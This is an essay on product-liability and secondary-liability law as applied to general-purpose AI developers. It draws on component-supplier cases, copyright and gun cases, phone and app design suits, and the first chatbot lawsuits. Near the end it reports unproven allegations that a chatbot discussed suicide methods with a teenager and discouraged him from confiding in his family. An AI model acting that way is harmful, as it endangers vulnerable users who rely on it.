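*Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, December 2023) applied the standard economic concepts of care, activity levels and unknown risks to ChatGPT, concentrating on the European Union's proposals, which Sarel found did not fit those concepts very well. The draft AI Liability Directive, which the EU has since withdrawn, could in practice have led to strict liability for high-risk systems and something like negligence for the rest. That division does not necessarily match the economic reasons for choosing between the two rules. Sarel also worried that linking liability to regulatory duties would lead companies to do more than the regulations required just to avoid lawsuits. Because its test case is an already general product, the article does not focus on whether the developer should have built something narrower.

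*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents a formal model in which a professional, such as an architect or a doctor, must choose between a safe option and a profitable one that may injure other people. An AI system recommends one of them. The recommendation is always correct when the system is reliable, but only half the time when it hallucinates, meaning that it relies on false information. A system that is reliable 80 percent of the time is therefore right 90 percent of the time. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the professional cannot see how much it has spent. The professional can pay to check the recommendation, which catches some hallucinations.

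If the professional is liable for the harm, he has the right incentives to check and to choose between the two options, but the developer has no reason to spend anything on reliability. Making the developer liable gives it a reason, but the professional may then use the system partly to shift the blame. De Chiara and colleagues find that professionals should be liable only when it is critical that they check. Once the underlying technology is accurate enough, society can do without the checks, and making the developer liable improves the system further. At intermediate levels of accuracy, better technology can make things worse because professionals may stop checking while checks are still worthwhile.

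The paper's model contains one risky activity, so the developer chooses how reliable the system is but not how many things it does. It still bears on breadth, because users of a single general-purpose system differ greatly in how well they can check its output. A programmer can run the code it writes, while a father who asks it for a medicine dose has little means of checking the answer. If the best liability rule depends on whether users can usefully check, no single choice of who is liable, developer or user, is likely to suit every use of the same system. The choice is easier for a narrow product because its users have more in common.

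De Chiara and colleagues also describe several related models. Dai and Singh study how liability and insurance payments affect doctors' decisions to use AI in treating patients, which is a narrow application. In Chen and Hua's model, a firm chooses how much to invest in safety and how much autonomy to give its AI, meaning how little control the user keeps. Liability can influence how autonomous a firm makes its AI, as it can influence how broad, but a highly autonomous system can still have only one job. Hay and Spier earlier studied ordinary products that users employ to injure others, and found that it may be desirable to make manufacturers pay whatever the users cannot. Under that rule, the developer of the underlying model would pay most of the damages owed by the pharmacy startup with $50,000 in the bank. The rule would also give the developer a reason to care which firms build on its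 model and for what purpose.

Legal rules can also affect specific design choices. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) find that a developer's liability depends partly on choices such as whether a system only quotes existing text or writes its own. These choices also affect the developer's chances of immunity under Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post. A developer that wanted the strongest claim to immunity might therefore build a system that only quotes, even if users would prefer one that can also summarize and explain. The law would then encourage a narrower, less capable product. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want courts to consider which technical designs their rulings encourage.

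## How courts treat makers of multi-use materials and parts

A company that sells steel, plastic film or electric motors to thousands of manufacturers cannot track what each one builds. Courts have long given such suppliers a defense called the component parts rule. It is the closest thing in older law to a liability shield for general-purpose products, and a developer whose model other firms build into their products would like to use it.

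### The component parts rule

In September 1996, a 25-year-old worker named McArthur Davis reached into a metal press at a microwave oven factory in Memphis to remove a piece of scrap. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. The press had a safety device that would stop it if anything broke a beam of infrared light, but the factory had turned the device off because the line's layout put a robot in the beam's path. Komatsu made the press, while Sharp, the factory's owner, had planned the line with another company.

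Davis sued Komatsu, and a federal appeals court asked Tennessee's highest court whether the state recognized the component parts rule. In the Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the judges answered that it did, and noted that every court to face the question had adopted the rule. They used the version in section 5 of the Restatement's volume on products liability. Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in only two situations:

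- The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The official comments to section 5 call it "unjust and inefficient" to make a supplier pay merely because a customer used a sound part badly. The supplier would have to learn enough about each customer's business to check decisions the customer is already responsible for. According to the comments, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a part specifically for the customer's product, helps alter the product to fit the part, or plays a large role in choosing the part. Building a part to the customer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough. A company that only sells and installs a press therefore has a good defense,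 but one that plans the production line around it may not.

Section 5 does not require a component to have many uses. The Tennessee judges relied partly on an earlier case about an industrial furnace, whose maker was not liable when a worker fell into a pit the customer had left open around it. A furnace that heats and stores metal is a fairly narrow product. The rule depends mainly on who designed the finished product, although courts often stress how versatile a material is.

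### Teflon in jaw implants

In *In re TMJ Implants* (1996), the Eighth Circuit applied the rule to Teflon, a material with a very wide range of uses. In the late 1960s, Charles Homsy, a researcher at a Houston hospital, invented a spongy material for implants. He founded Vitek, which made the material from Teflon resin and used it in artificial jaw joints, with a layer of Teflon film to protect against wear. DuPont made the resin and the film, which other customers used in aircraft bearings, frying pans, pipe insulation and solar collectors.

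DuPont knew what Homsy was planning, and in 1967 it told the hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical use and had not done the necessary long-term studies. It also pointed to published reports that Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in weight-bearing joints. Homsy replied that DuPont's account of the research was "crucially incomplete" and that later work had solved the problem. The hospital signed a disclaimer, and DuPont filled the orders. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Vitek to sell the jaw implants in 1983, but by the late 1980s the film was breaking into particles. Patients reported pain and damage to the surrounding bone.

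Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. They argued that the film's design was defective for a use DuPont could foresee, and that DuPont should have warned patients and their doctors. The Eighth Circuit ruled for DuPont in about 280 cases without a trial. It reasoned that the film was sound, that the mistake was Vitek's choice to use it, and that a film designed differently would have been a different material. The court called the foreseeability of the implant's risks "irrelevant," because otherwise a supplier would need an expert in every customer's line of business. It rejected the negligence claim for the same reasons.

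This protection is much stronger than what a chatbot company gets by arguing that it could not foresee a particular use, because DuPont knew how Vitek meant to use the film and was still not liable to the patients.

Judge Heaney dissented. He agreed that suppliers should not have to research every possible use of their materials, but there was evidence that DuPont already knew Teflon would break up in a jaw, whatever the implant's design. He wanted a jury to decide whether DuPont should have stopped selling to Vitek, or at least warned it better.

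Heaney has the better argument about the burden of learning about risks. But a duty to warn Vitek might not have helped the patients, because DuPont had already pointed out the danger to Homsy and he had dismissed it. Only a duty to stop selling would clearly have protected them.

### Why suppliers keep their distance

The Eighth Circuit noted that a supplier may be liable if it specially designed a part for a particular use or had some control over the final product's design. A supplier is therefore safest when it sells one standard material to everyone and leaves design to its customers. The law firm Hodgson Russ tells suppliers that companies selling off-the-shelf parts or raw materials "frequently avoid liability," but warns them about becoming substantially involved in a customer's design. DuPont had kept its distance from Vitek, telling it in 1977 that DuPont made no medical grades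 of Teflon, did not do the long-term studies that medical use required, and expected customers to accept full responsibility.

This can discourage a supplier from making a safer, more specialized product. Suppose ordinary film causes $10 million of injuries when implant makers use it. For $1 million, the supplier could develop a tougher medical film and help design the implant around it, reducing the injuries to $2 million. The supplier owes nothing if it sells only ordinary film, but if it develops the medical film, it may have to pay for the remaining $2 million of injuries. Preventing $8 million of harm would then cost it $3 million. An implant maker would have good reason to cover that $3 million if it expected to pay for the injuries itself, but much less reason if it expected to go bankrupt, as Vitek did.

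The rule in this example gives the supplier a limited incentive to favor breadth, because it rewards keeping the material unspecialized but not finding more uses for it.

### DuPont won, and suppliers left

The component parts rule protected DuPont from damages but not from lawsuits. The economists Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 suits on behalf of 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and by either of two estimates the company's legal costs were thousands of times its revenue from the implants. Galasso and Luo put the revenue at a few thousand dollars in total and the legal costs at more than $40 million. The House Judiciary Committee (1998), in *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act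 of 1998*, gives lower figures of less than $100 in sales and "several million dollars" in legal costs.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey cited by Galasso and Luo, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others required customers to cover any legal costs and prove that they had the insurance and assets to do so. Leaving the market cost suppliers very little. According to the House committee, permanent implants used only about 0.002 percent as much polyester yarn as other markets did.

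Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Under the Act, a company that supplies materials or parts for an implant is liable only if it also made the implant, sold the implant, or delivered something that did not meet the contract or specifications. It can ask a judge to dismiss the case early, before the patient's lawyers can demand most of its documents. If the case against the manufacturer later shows that the supplier's negligence helped cause the injury, the court can bring the supplier back. If the patient requests this, the court must also find that the other defendants are unlikely to pay in full. The Act does not cover claims over silicone gel breast implants.

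The House committee said the bill would generally codify protections that suppliers already had, so the Act mainly made those protections cheaper to use. When President Clinton signed it, he said that suppliers had never been found liable but feared that their legal costs would far exceed their profits (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1998).

### What happened to implant research

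Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier might leave a market instead of raising its price. For example, suppose the most that implant makers would pay for a unit of material ranges evenly from nothing to $1, and the material costs nothing to produce. The supplier earns most by charging 50 cents, and half of the implant makers buy. If each unit also brings an expected 40 cents of legal costs, the best price is 70 cents and only 30 percent buy. Once expected legal costs exceed $1 per unit, no implant maker would pay enough to cover them, so the supplier leaves. It can still sell to makers of frying pans and pipes, so it has almost as much reason as before to improve the material. The model therefore predicts that research will fall among the implant makers but not at the supplier.

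To test this, Galasso and Luo counted American medical device patents by application date from 1985 to 1995, in 2,696 narrow technical categories. They compared implant categories, where at least 80 percent of patents involved implants, with all other medical device categories before and after Vitek's bankruptcy in 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants to see whether the problem had spread to other devices.

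From 1990 on, the average implant category produced about 36 percent fewer patents than it would have if it had kept pace with the comparison group (0.56 fewer a year, from an expected 1.54). The decline grew over time as more suppliers left. It affected companies of every size but was smallest for the six with the most patents, which may have found it easier to reassure suppliers or buy abroad. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate. Research on the materials themselves did not fall, even at DuPont.

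Implant patents might also have fallen because patients wanted fewer implants after the scandals, or because implant makers feared lawsuits against themselves. Galasso and Luo found no significant drop in implant procedures compared with other procedures. They also found that American companies' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, which sold to the same American patients under the same product liability law but had easier access to suppliers outside the United States. This comparison is the best evidence that the loss of suppliers mattered, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

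The evidence that the 1998 Act solved the problem is weaker. Implant patenting recovered to its earlier relative level after four or five years, but Galasso and Luo call the pattern "only suggestive." Implant makers had also been looking for new materials and offering suppliers better contracts. A year after the Act passed, the trade publication Clinica reported only a modest improvement in supply, in *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers*.

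A fall in innovation also does not prove that the lawsuits did more harm than good. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but their estimate does not fully include the injuries those devices might have caused. Vitek's jaw implant was also an innovation, and surgeons liked it at first.

Lawsuits against device makers seem to have had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that companies introduced fewer new products in the categories where people sued. The decline did not spread to other categories, patenting did not slow, and the lawsuits appeared to make devices safer. One likely reason is that a device maker can redesign its product. DuPont could not make Teflon suit every implant, so its main choices were to charge more, demand protection from customers or stop selling.

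### Two California limits

In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's highest court rejected strict liability and negligence claims against companies that had sold valves and pumps to the Navy. A man who served on a warship had later died of a cancer caused by asbestos, but the asbestos came from materials that other companies had made. Ramakrishnan quotes the court's doubt that manufacturers could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of every product that someone might use with theirs. This reasoning is most persuasive when a supplier cannot tell how customers will use its product. It would have been less persuasive in the case of DuPont, which knew what Vitek was making.

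The same court limited the component parts rule in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016). Flavio Ramos, who worked for a company that made metal castings, alleged that fumes and dust from metals and other raw materials had damaged his lungs. The suppliers argued that the rule protected them because his employer turned their materials into finished products. The court let his lawsuit continue because his alleged injuries came from using the materials as their sellers intended, not from a finished product. California's model jury instructions, which Justia publishes as *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, now tell judges that the rule does not apply to such injuries.

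### Is a general-purpose model a component?

The component parts rule would do little to protect a developer whose own chatbot tells a father the wrong dose, since no other company made the finished product. Even if the developer also sells the model as a component, the father's claim resembles Ramos's, because he used the developer's product as the developer intended.

The developer has a better argument when the pharmacy startup builds its dosing assistant on the model. The startup chose the use, as Vitek did, and should know more about pharmacies than the developer does. But the patient could reply that the model was defective. Teflon film could not be redesigned without becoming a different material, whereas a developer can train a model to ask for a child's weight without making it less general. If the original model tends to invent doses, it resembles a cracked bolt, and the developer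 should be liable under section 5. If the model was sound and the startup's fine-tuning removed a safeguard, the mistake looks more like Vitek's.

The developer's liability also depends on its involvement in the startup's work. Selling access to a model and publishing instructions for it probably counts as technical advice. But if the developer's engineers help choose the training data and decide how the assistant should respond to parents, they may be participating substantially in its design. The developer would then have a legal reason to withhold help that could make the assistant safer, like the film supplier that avoids making a medical grade.

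A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also see far more of how customers use its product than DuPont could. It can log requests, notice that thousands of them concern children's medicines, and cut off a customer whose product is giving dangerous answers. The Eighth Circuit worried that suppliers would have to hire experts in every customer's business, but reading logs of the model's own answers would often cost much less. Courts might therefore find Heaney's dissent more convincing for AI than the majority found it for Teflon. A developer that publishes its model's weights is closer to DuPont's position, since it may never learn who is using them. That could give developers another reason to publish weights, besides making injuries harder to trace.

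Galasso and Luo think AI suppliers could withdraw as implant suppliers did, because a few large suppliers serve many startups that might go bankrupt, and the harms are hard to predict. A developer that fears liability might forbid customers to use its model for medicine. Liability would then reduce the model's uses instead of rewarding breadth. But implants brought DuPont almost no revenue, so it had little to lose by leaving. A developer that earns a lot from health questions would have more reason to stay, and it could respond as the device makers did, by making its product safer.

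## How courts treat sellers of tools that customers misuse

Vitek chose the wrong material, but it was trying to make a working implant. Other customers use what they buy to break the law or to drive recklessly, and the people they hurt often sue the seller. These plaintiffs may accuse the seller of taking part in the customer's wrong, which lawyers call secondary liability, or of being careless itself. A product's many lawful uses are a good defense against the claim of taking part, because they give the seller an innocent reason for making the sale. They are a weaker defense against the claim of carelessness, since a seller with innocent motives can still leave out a cheap safeguard.

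### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

The best-known American protection for sellers of products with both lawful and unlawful uses comes from copyright law. In *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), Universal and Disney sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because Betamax owners were copying their programs without permission. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. It adapted a patent-law rule that protects sellers of ordinary goods when buyers use them to infringe a patent. The Court held that selling a copying device does not make the seller liable for buyers' infringement if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

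The main lawful use of Sony's Betamax was recording a broadcast to watch later. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, recounts that the major sports leagues did not object to this, and that the children's television host Mr. Rogers testified in favor of it. The Court decided that such recording was lawful even when the copyright owner objected. The justices had first voted five to four against Sony, but Justice O'Connor changed her mind.

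This test does not reward breadth as such, because a recorder with one substantial lawful use passes, and adding more uses gives its seller no further protection. The narrow dosing calculator would pass as easily as the general chatbot. A company whose product was good only for piracy would have a strong reason to add one real lawful use, but a developer whose model already writes emails would gain nothing under the test by adding help with car repair.

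Lawful uses also do not protect a seller that encourages unlawful ones. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), two companies had distributed free file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films illegally from one another's computers. An appeals court ruled that *Sony* protected the companies because the software could also share lawful files, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. A company that distributes a device to promote infringement is liable for the resulting infringement "regardless of the device's lawful uses," according to the summary of the case on Open Casebook. The companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that had lost in court. They had not tried to develop filters, and their advertising revenue rose with use of the software. The justices cautioned that the lack of filters would not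 have been enough by itself to make the companies liable.

The Supreme Court extended this protection in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about customers sharing music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-step policy that began with polite warnings. Ochoa notes that Cox closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement in those two years and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

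All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, six justices joined Justice Thomas's opinion, while Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result. Under the majority's rule, a company is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the company induced infringement or provided a service tailored to it, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Sotomayor would have left room for liability based on ordinary aiding and abetting. But she did not think the record companies had shown that Cox meant to help anyone infringe, because the infringement notices identified internet connections, which a household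 or university dormitory might share.

Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony sold a recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, so it could not know which buyers would break the law. Cox dealt with its customers every month and could close their accounts. This criticism applies more strongly to a chatbot company, which keeps the account open and also generates every answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the decision will make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' infringement. But it describes this as an advantage for companies that "do not themselves infringe copyrights," and a developer whose model reproduces a copyrighted chapter may not qualify.

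The decision also leaves other kinds of secondary liability in place. A company can still be liable if it profits directly from infringement it can stop. The appeals court rejected that claim against Cox because Cox charged a flat monthly fee, whatever its customers downloaded. Ochoa thinks some courts may decide differently about services that depend on advertising. In trademark law, *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982) makes a manufacturer liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. A supplier with many lawful customers could be liable under that rule after one well-documented complaint.

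### Sugar, morphine and social media

Criminal courts faced a similar question about suppliers decades before the Betamax. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), prosecutors charged people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers, arguing that the sellers had joined the distillers' conspiracy. Judge Learned Hand had thrown out the convictions in the appeals court because he thought a seller had to promote the buyer's venture and have some stake in it, not merely know about it. The Supreme Court agreed with the result for a narrower reason. The evidence did not show that the sellers knew of any conspiracy, and nobody can join an agreement without knowing that it exists.

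In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a mail-order drug company's conviction for conspiracy. The company had supplied morphine to a doctor in a small South Carolina town, eventually sending him 5,000 to 6,000 tablets a month, enough for about 400 doses a day. Federal officials had warned the company that doctors with drug convictions were buying from it, but it kept offering bulk discounts.

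The drug company lost and the sugar sellers won, although morphine also has important lawful uses. The Court pointed out that morphine is more dangerous than sugar, and that the law restricts its sale for that reason. A huge order for morphine is therefore much better evidence of what the buyer is planning than a huge order for sugar. The company's sales methods then helped show that it wanted the doctor's illegal business to continue. By this reasoning, a developer that lets the public ask its chatbot about chemistry resembles the sugar sellers. It would look more like the drug company if it offered a discount to an anonymous customer ordering thousands of fake bank messages a day.

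The Supreme Court drew on the same ideas in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting certain acts of terrorism. They alleged that the platforms' algorithms recommended the group's posts to likely sympathizers, and that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money.

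The justices ruled unanimously for the companies, even assuming all of this was true. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. The companies had treated the Islamic State like their billions of other users, and their algorithms matched posts to viewers regardless of what the posts were about. The Court remarked that criminals also use cell phones and email. It left open whether the result might differ for a company that supplied unusually dangerous goods or gave a terrorist group unusual help, and cited *Direct Sales*.

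Unlike the old telephone companies, which had to serve everyone, these companies could have closed the accounts. New York's highest court had already protected a company with that power in *Lunney v. Prodigy Services* (1999), where an impostor had opened email accounts in a teenager's name and sent offensive messages. The judges compared Prodigy to a telephone company because nobody expects an email provider to supervise its customers' conversations. AI developers' ability to refuse requests therefore does not rule out similar protection, but the comparison is much weaker if the chatbot wrote the offensive message.

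### Guns

A gun has far fewer uses than an internet connection, but gun makers have some of the strongest protection of any American industry. Most of it comes from the 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil lawsuits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The Act has an exception for defective designs, but if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, it treats the shooting as the only proximate cause of the injury. A maker can therefore rely on the Act even if it expected such shootings.

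Another exception applies to companies that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns and thereby cause an injury. Mexico relied on it in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), alleging that American manufacturers had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. Mexico said the manufacturers knew that some dealers regularly did this, kept supplying them through wholesalers, and made models that appealed to cartel members.

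The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred the lawsuit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. Failing to stop dealers from breaking the law did not count as helping them, and Mexico had not identified particular dealers whom the manufacturers had chosen to help. Justice Kagan's opinion also noted that many ordinary Americans lawfully buy the military-style rifles Mexico complained about, which gave the manufacturers an innocent explanation for their designs. The Court did not decide whether the cartels' crimes were too remote from the manufacturers' conduct.

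Before the Act, some victims argued that selling handguns was an abnormally dangerous activity, which would have made the sellers strictly liable. The highest court of the District of Columbia rejected this in *Delahanty v. Hinckley* (1989), a case brought by a police officer wounded in the attempt to assassinate President Reagan. The judges reasoned that the danger came from what people did with handguns, not from selling them. That reasoning doesn't depend on how many uses a product has, so it would protect the seller of a narrow hacking tool as much as the developer of a general-purpose model.

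Maryland's highest court also refused to call gun sales abnormally dangerous in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985). But it made an exception for "Saturday Night Specials," which are cheap, easily hidden handguns. The court held that their makers would be strictly liable to people whom criminals shot with them, because it thought the guns were good for little besides crime. The state legislature abolished this liability three years later.

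### A phone and a speed display

The lawsuits over phones and driving were mostly about the seller's own carelessness. On December 24, 2014, a driver in Texas was using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, when he hit a car stopped on the highway. The crash killed five-year-old Moriah Modisette and injured her parents and sister. The family sued Apple for selling the iPhone without a lockout that would disable FaceTime at highway speed. Apple had applied for a patent on lockout technology in 2008, describing texting while driving as "a major concern."

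In *Modisette v. Apple Inc.* (2018), the California Court of Appeal accepted that such crashes were foreseeable and that this favored a duty of care, as did the certainty of the family's injuries, the goal of preventing future harm, and moral blame. It still ruled that Apple owed the family no duty, because its design was only remotely connected to the crash and a duty would place too great a burden on Apple and the community. The court wrote that Apple had made the behavior of the driver, Wilhelm, possible just as the maker of a map, a radio or a cup of hot coffee might, and that "[n]othing that Apple did induced Wilhelm's reckless driving." The family's strict liability claim did not depend on a duty of care, but it failed because the design was not a proximate cause of the injuries.

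Other judges agreed. ISHN's *Apple has swatted away distracted driving lawsuits without much trouble so far* reports that at least five similar cases failed before trial.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, fared worse in court over its Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who had died in a high-speed crash claimed that the filter and the app's reward system had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. A lower court had dismissed the case under Section 230, the immunity statute for websites. The appeals court reversed, holding that the statute did not block the claim because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from its role as a publisher. The court did not decide whether Snap had been careless or had caused the crash.

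That ruling also covers only the company's own design choices. EFF, a digital rights group, explains that the parents could not have blamed Snap for publishing other users' videos of speeding, even if those videos had inspired their sons.

A year later, Georgia's highest court considered a manufacturer's duty in *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2022). Christal McGee had crashed into Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour, after allegedly telling her passengers that she wanted to reach 100 and post it on Snapchat. A lower appeals court had ruled that a manufacturer has no duty to design against intentional, wrongful misuse by someone else. Justice Colvin rejected that blanket exception, holding that a manufacturer must use reasonable care to choose a design that reduces foreseeable risks, regardless of who uses the product or how badly they behave.

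The Maynards alleged that Snap knew drivers were using the filter in a game to reach 100 miles an hour, knew of at least one earlier crash, and had designed its products to encourage such behavior. The court treated Snap's warning not to "Snap and drive" as a further sign that Snap could foresee the danger. These allegations were enough to establish a duty at that stage of the case. The court did not decide whether the design was careless, and sent the question of proximate cause back to the lower court.

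Two justices dissented. Justice Bethel argued that a manufacturer should have to anticipate only lawful uses of a lawful product. That rule would greatly protect general-purpose developers, since most deliberate misuse would be unlawful. Justice Warren replied that Bethel's argument was appealing but had no legal authority. She also worried that companies would spend heavily on cases they would eventually win. In *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, the law professor Goldman complains more broadly that the decision leaves every internet service unsure of what it owes when criminals misuse its tools.

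### Why Apple won and Snap did not

Snapchat is also a fairly general product. People use it to send messages, photos and videos, and nearly all of that is harmless. Those uses did not protect Snap because the Maynards were complaining only about the Speed Filter, which Snap could have removed without changing the rest of the app. A lockout on the iPhone might have been harder to limit to drivers, since it is hard to distinguish a driver from a passenger by the phone's speed.

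The Modisettes were also asking for one specific change, which makes the contrast less clear. They described a missing safeguard that Apple had already invented, while the judges described a phone that had made bad driving possible. A more useful distinction is between adding something that encourages dangerous behavior and merely failing to prevent it. Colvin relied on this distinction in a footnote, stressing that nobody had accused Apple of encouraging reckless driving, but that part of the opinion lacked majority support.

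The two states also use different tests for duty. California courts weigh foreseeability against several policy factors, while Georgia courts rely mainly on foreseeability. A Georgia court might have let the Modisettes past the duty stage and then dismissed their case for lack of proximate cause, so the outcomes do not prove that a general device carries less legal risk than a single feature.

Under Georgia law, jurors deciding whether a product's design was careless may consider its "utility for multiple uses", but this is only one of more than a dozen factors. The others include how likely the danger is and whether the company could remove it without making the product less useful.

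*Modisette* would only partly help the chatbot company in the father's story. The iPhone in that case distracted a driver, whereas the chatbot's answer was itself the source of the danger because it named the dose. The company could make better use of the case if someone crashed while reading a recipe on the chatbot's app.

### Sellers who saw the harm coming

The usual explanation for why makers of general tools are protected from liability is that they cannot foresee what customers will do. Some decisions support this. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey sued companies whose fertilizer had allegedly gone into the bomb. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies in 1999, partly because the misuse was not "objectively foreseeable," in the words Colvin quotes. An Oklahoma court gave a similar reason in 2011 for rejecting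 a claim that phone makers should have warned people about using phones while driving.

Apple had described the danger in a patent application, and Cox had received 163,000 infringement notices, yet both won. Apple won because of policy limits on duty, and Cox because liability required intent. Neither defense requires the seller to have been unaware of the misuse, so the protection can last long after a type of misuse has become common knowledge. A developer that studies how scammers use its model and publishes the results does not become their accomplice because of what it learns.

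A developer's knowledge that customers misuse its tool can hurt it if a victim accuses it of carelessness. Suppose a stalker uploads a woman's holiday photos to a general chatbot, uses it to work out her address, and attacks her at home. If she sues the developer for helping him, she will probably lose unless it promoted such searches or gave him special help, even if it knew that hundreds of other users had done the same thing. But those hundreds of cases would be her best evidence that it designed the photo feature carelessly. A Georgia court would probably find that the developer owed her a duty of care, although she would still have to prove carelessness and proximate cause.

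A California court would also consider how closely the design was connected to the attack and how much a duty would burden everyone else. Breadth could help the developer on the question of burden if the only solution was to stop the model from discussing photos at all, because millions of people would lose something useful. It would help much less if the developer could train the model to refuse to locate private homes. If the developer had advertised the chatbot's ability to find where any photo was taken, its position would be closer to Snap's than to Apple's, even though most of its customers only wanted help with recipes and work emails.

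## What the first lawsuits over chatbots show

Families, injured bystanders and state governments are now suing chatbot companies, and several of the suits concern crimes that a user committed with a chatbot's alleged help. Almost nothing alleged in these cases has been proven yet. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit at the start, the judge assumes the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would allow the suit.

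### The ruling against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many designed by other users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to one modeled on a figure from *Game of Thrones* and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead.

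Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also accepted that, if the allegations were true, releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk of harm, which is enough for a duty of care in Florida. She dismissed a claim that the company intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

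Character.AI relied mainly on a First Amendment free speech defense, but Conway declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The company would have struggled to argue that it foresaw no particular use. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that one founder had spoken of building something to "replace your mom" rather than replace Google.

Google also stayed in the case. Garcia alleged that it had contributed to the app's underlying language model and helped integrate it. A supplier that takes part in integrating its component can be liable under the component parts rule that protected DuPont. No other ruling so far comes as close to deciding when the supplier of an underlying model is liable for another company's chatbot. But Google had a closer relationship with Character.AI than a developer has with the thousands of startups that rent its model. Character.AI's founders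 had worked on chatbots at Google, which later licensed their technology and rehired them.

Character.AI wanted an early appeal on the speech question, and the free-speech group FIRE supported the appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not publish. Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of unproven facts, and other judges do not have to follow it.

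### Suicides and delusions

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. He killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They argue that the harm was foreseeable, relying partly on the company's own records. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations.

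In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI blamed Adam's "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other kinds of misuse. It pointed out that its terms forbid using the product for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent, and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The terms are weak evidence that his use was unforeseeable, because companies don't usually forbid uses they haven't foreseen. They better support an argument that Adam was partly to blame, which the maker of a narrow product could also make.

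Many similar suits are now before one judge. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve of them, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) calls them the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. Coordination means only that the cases share enough questions to prepare for trial together.

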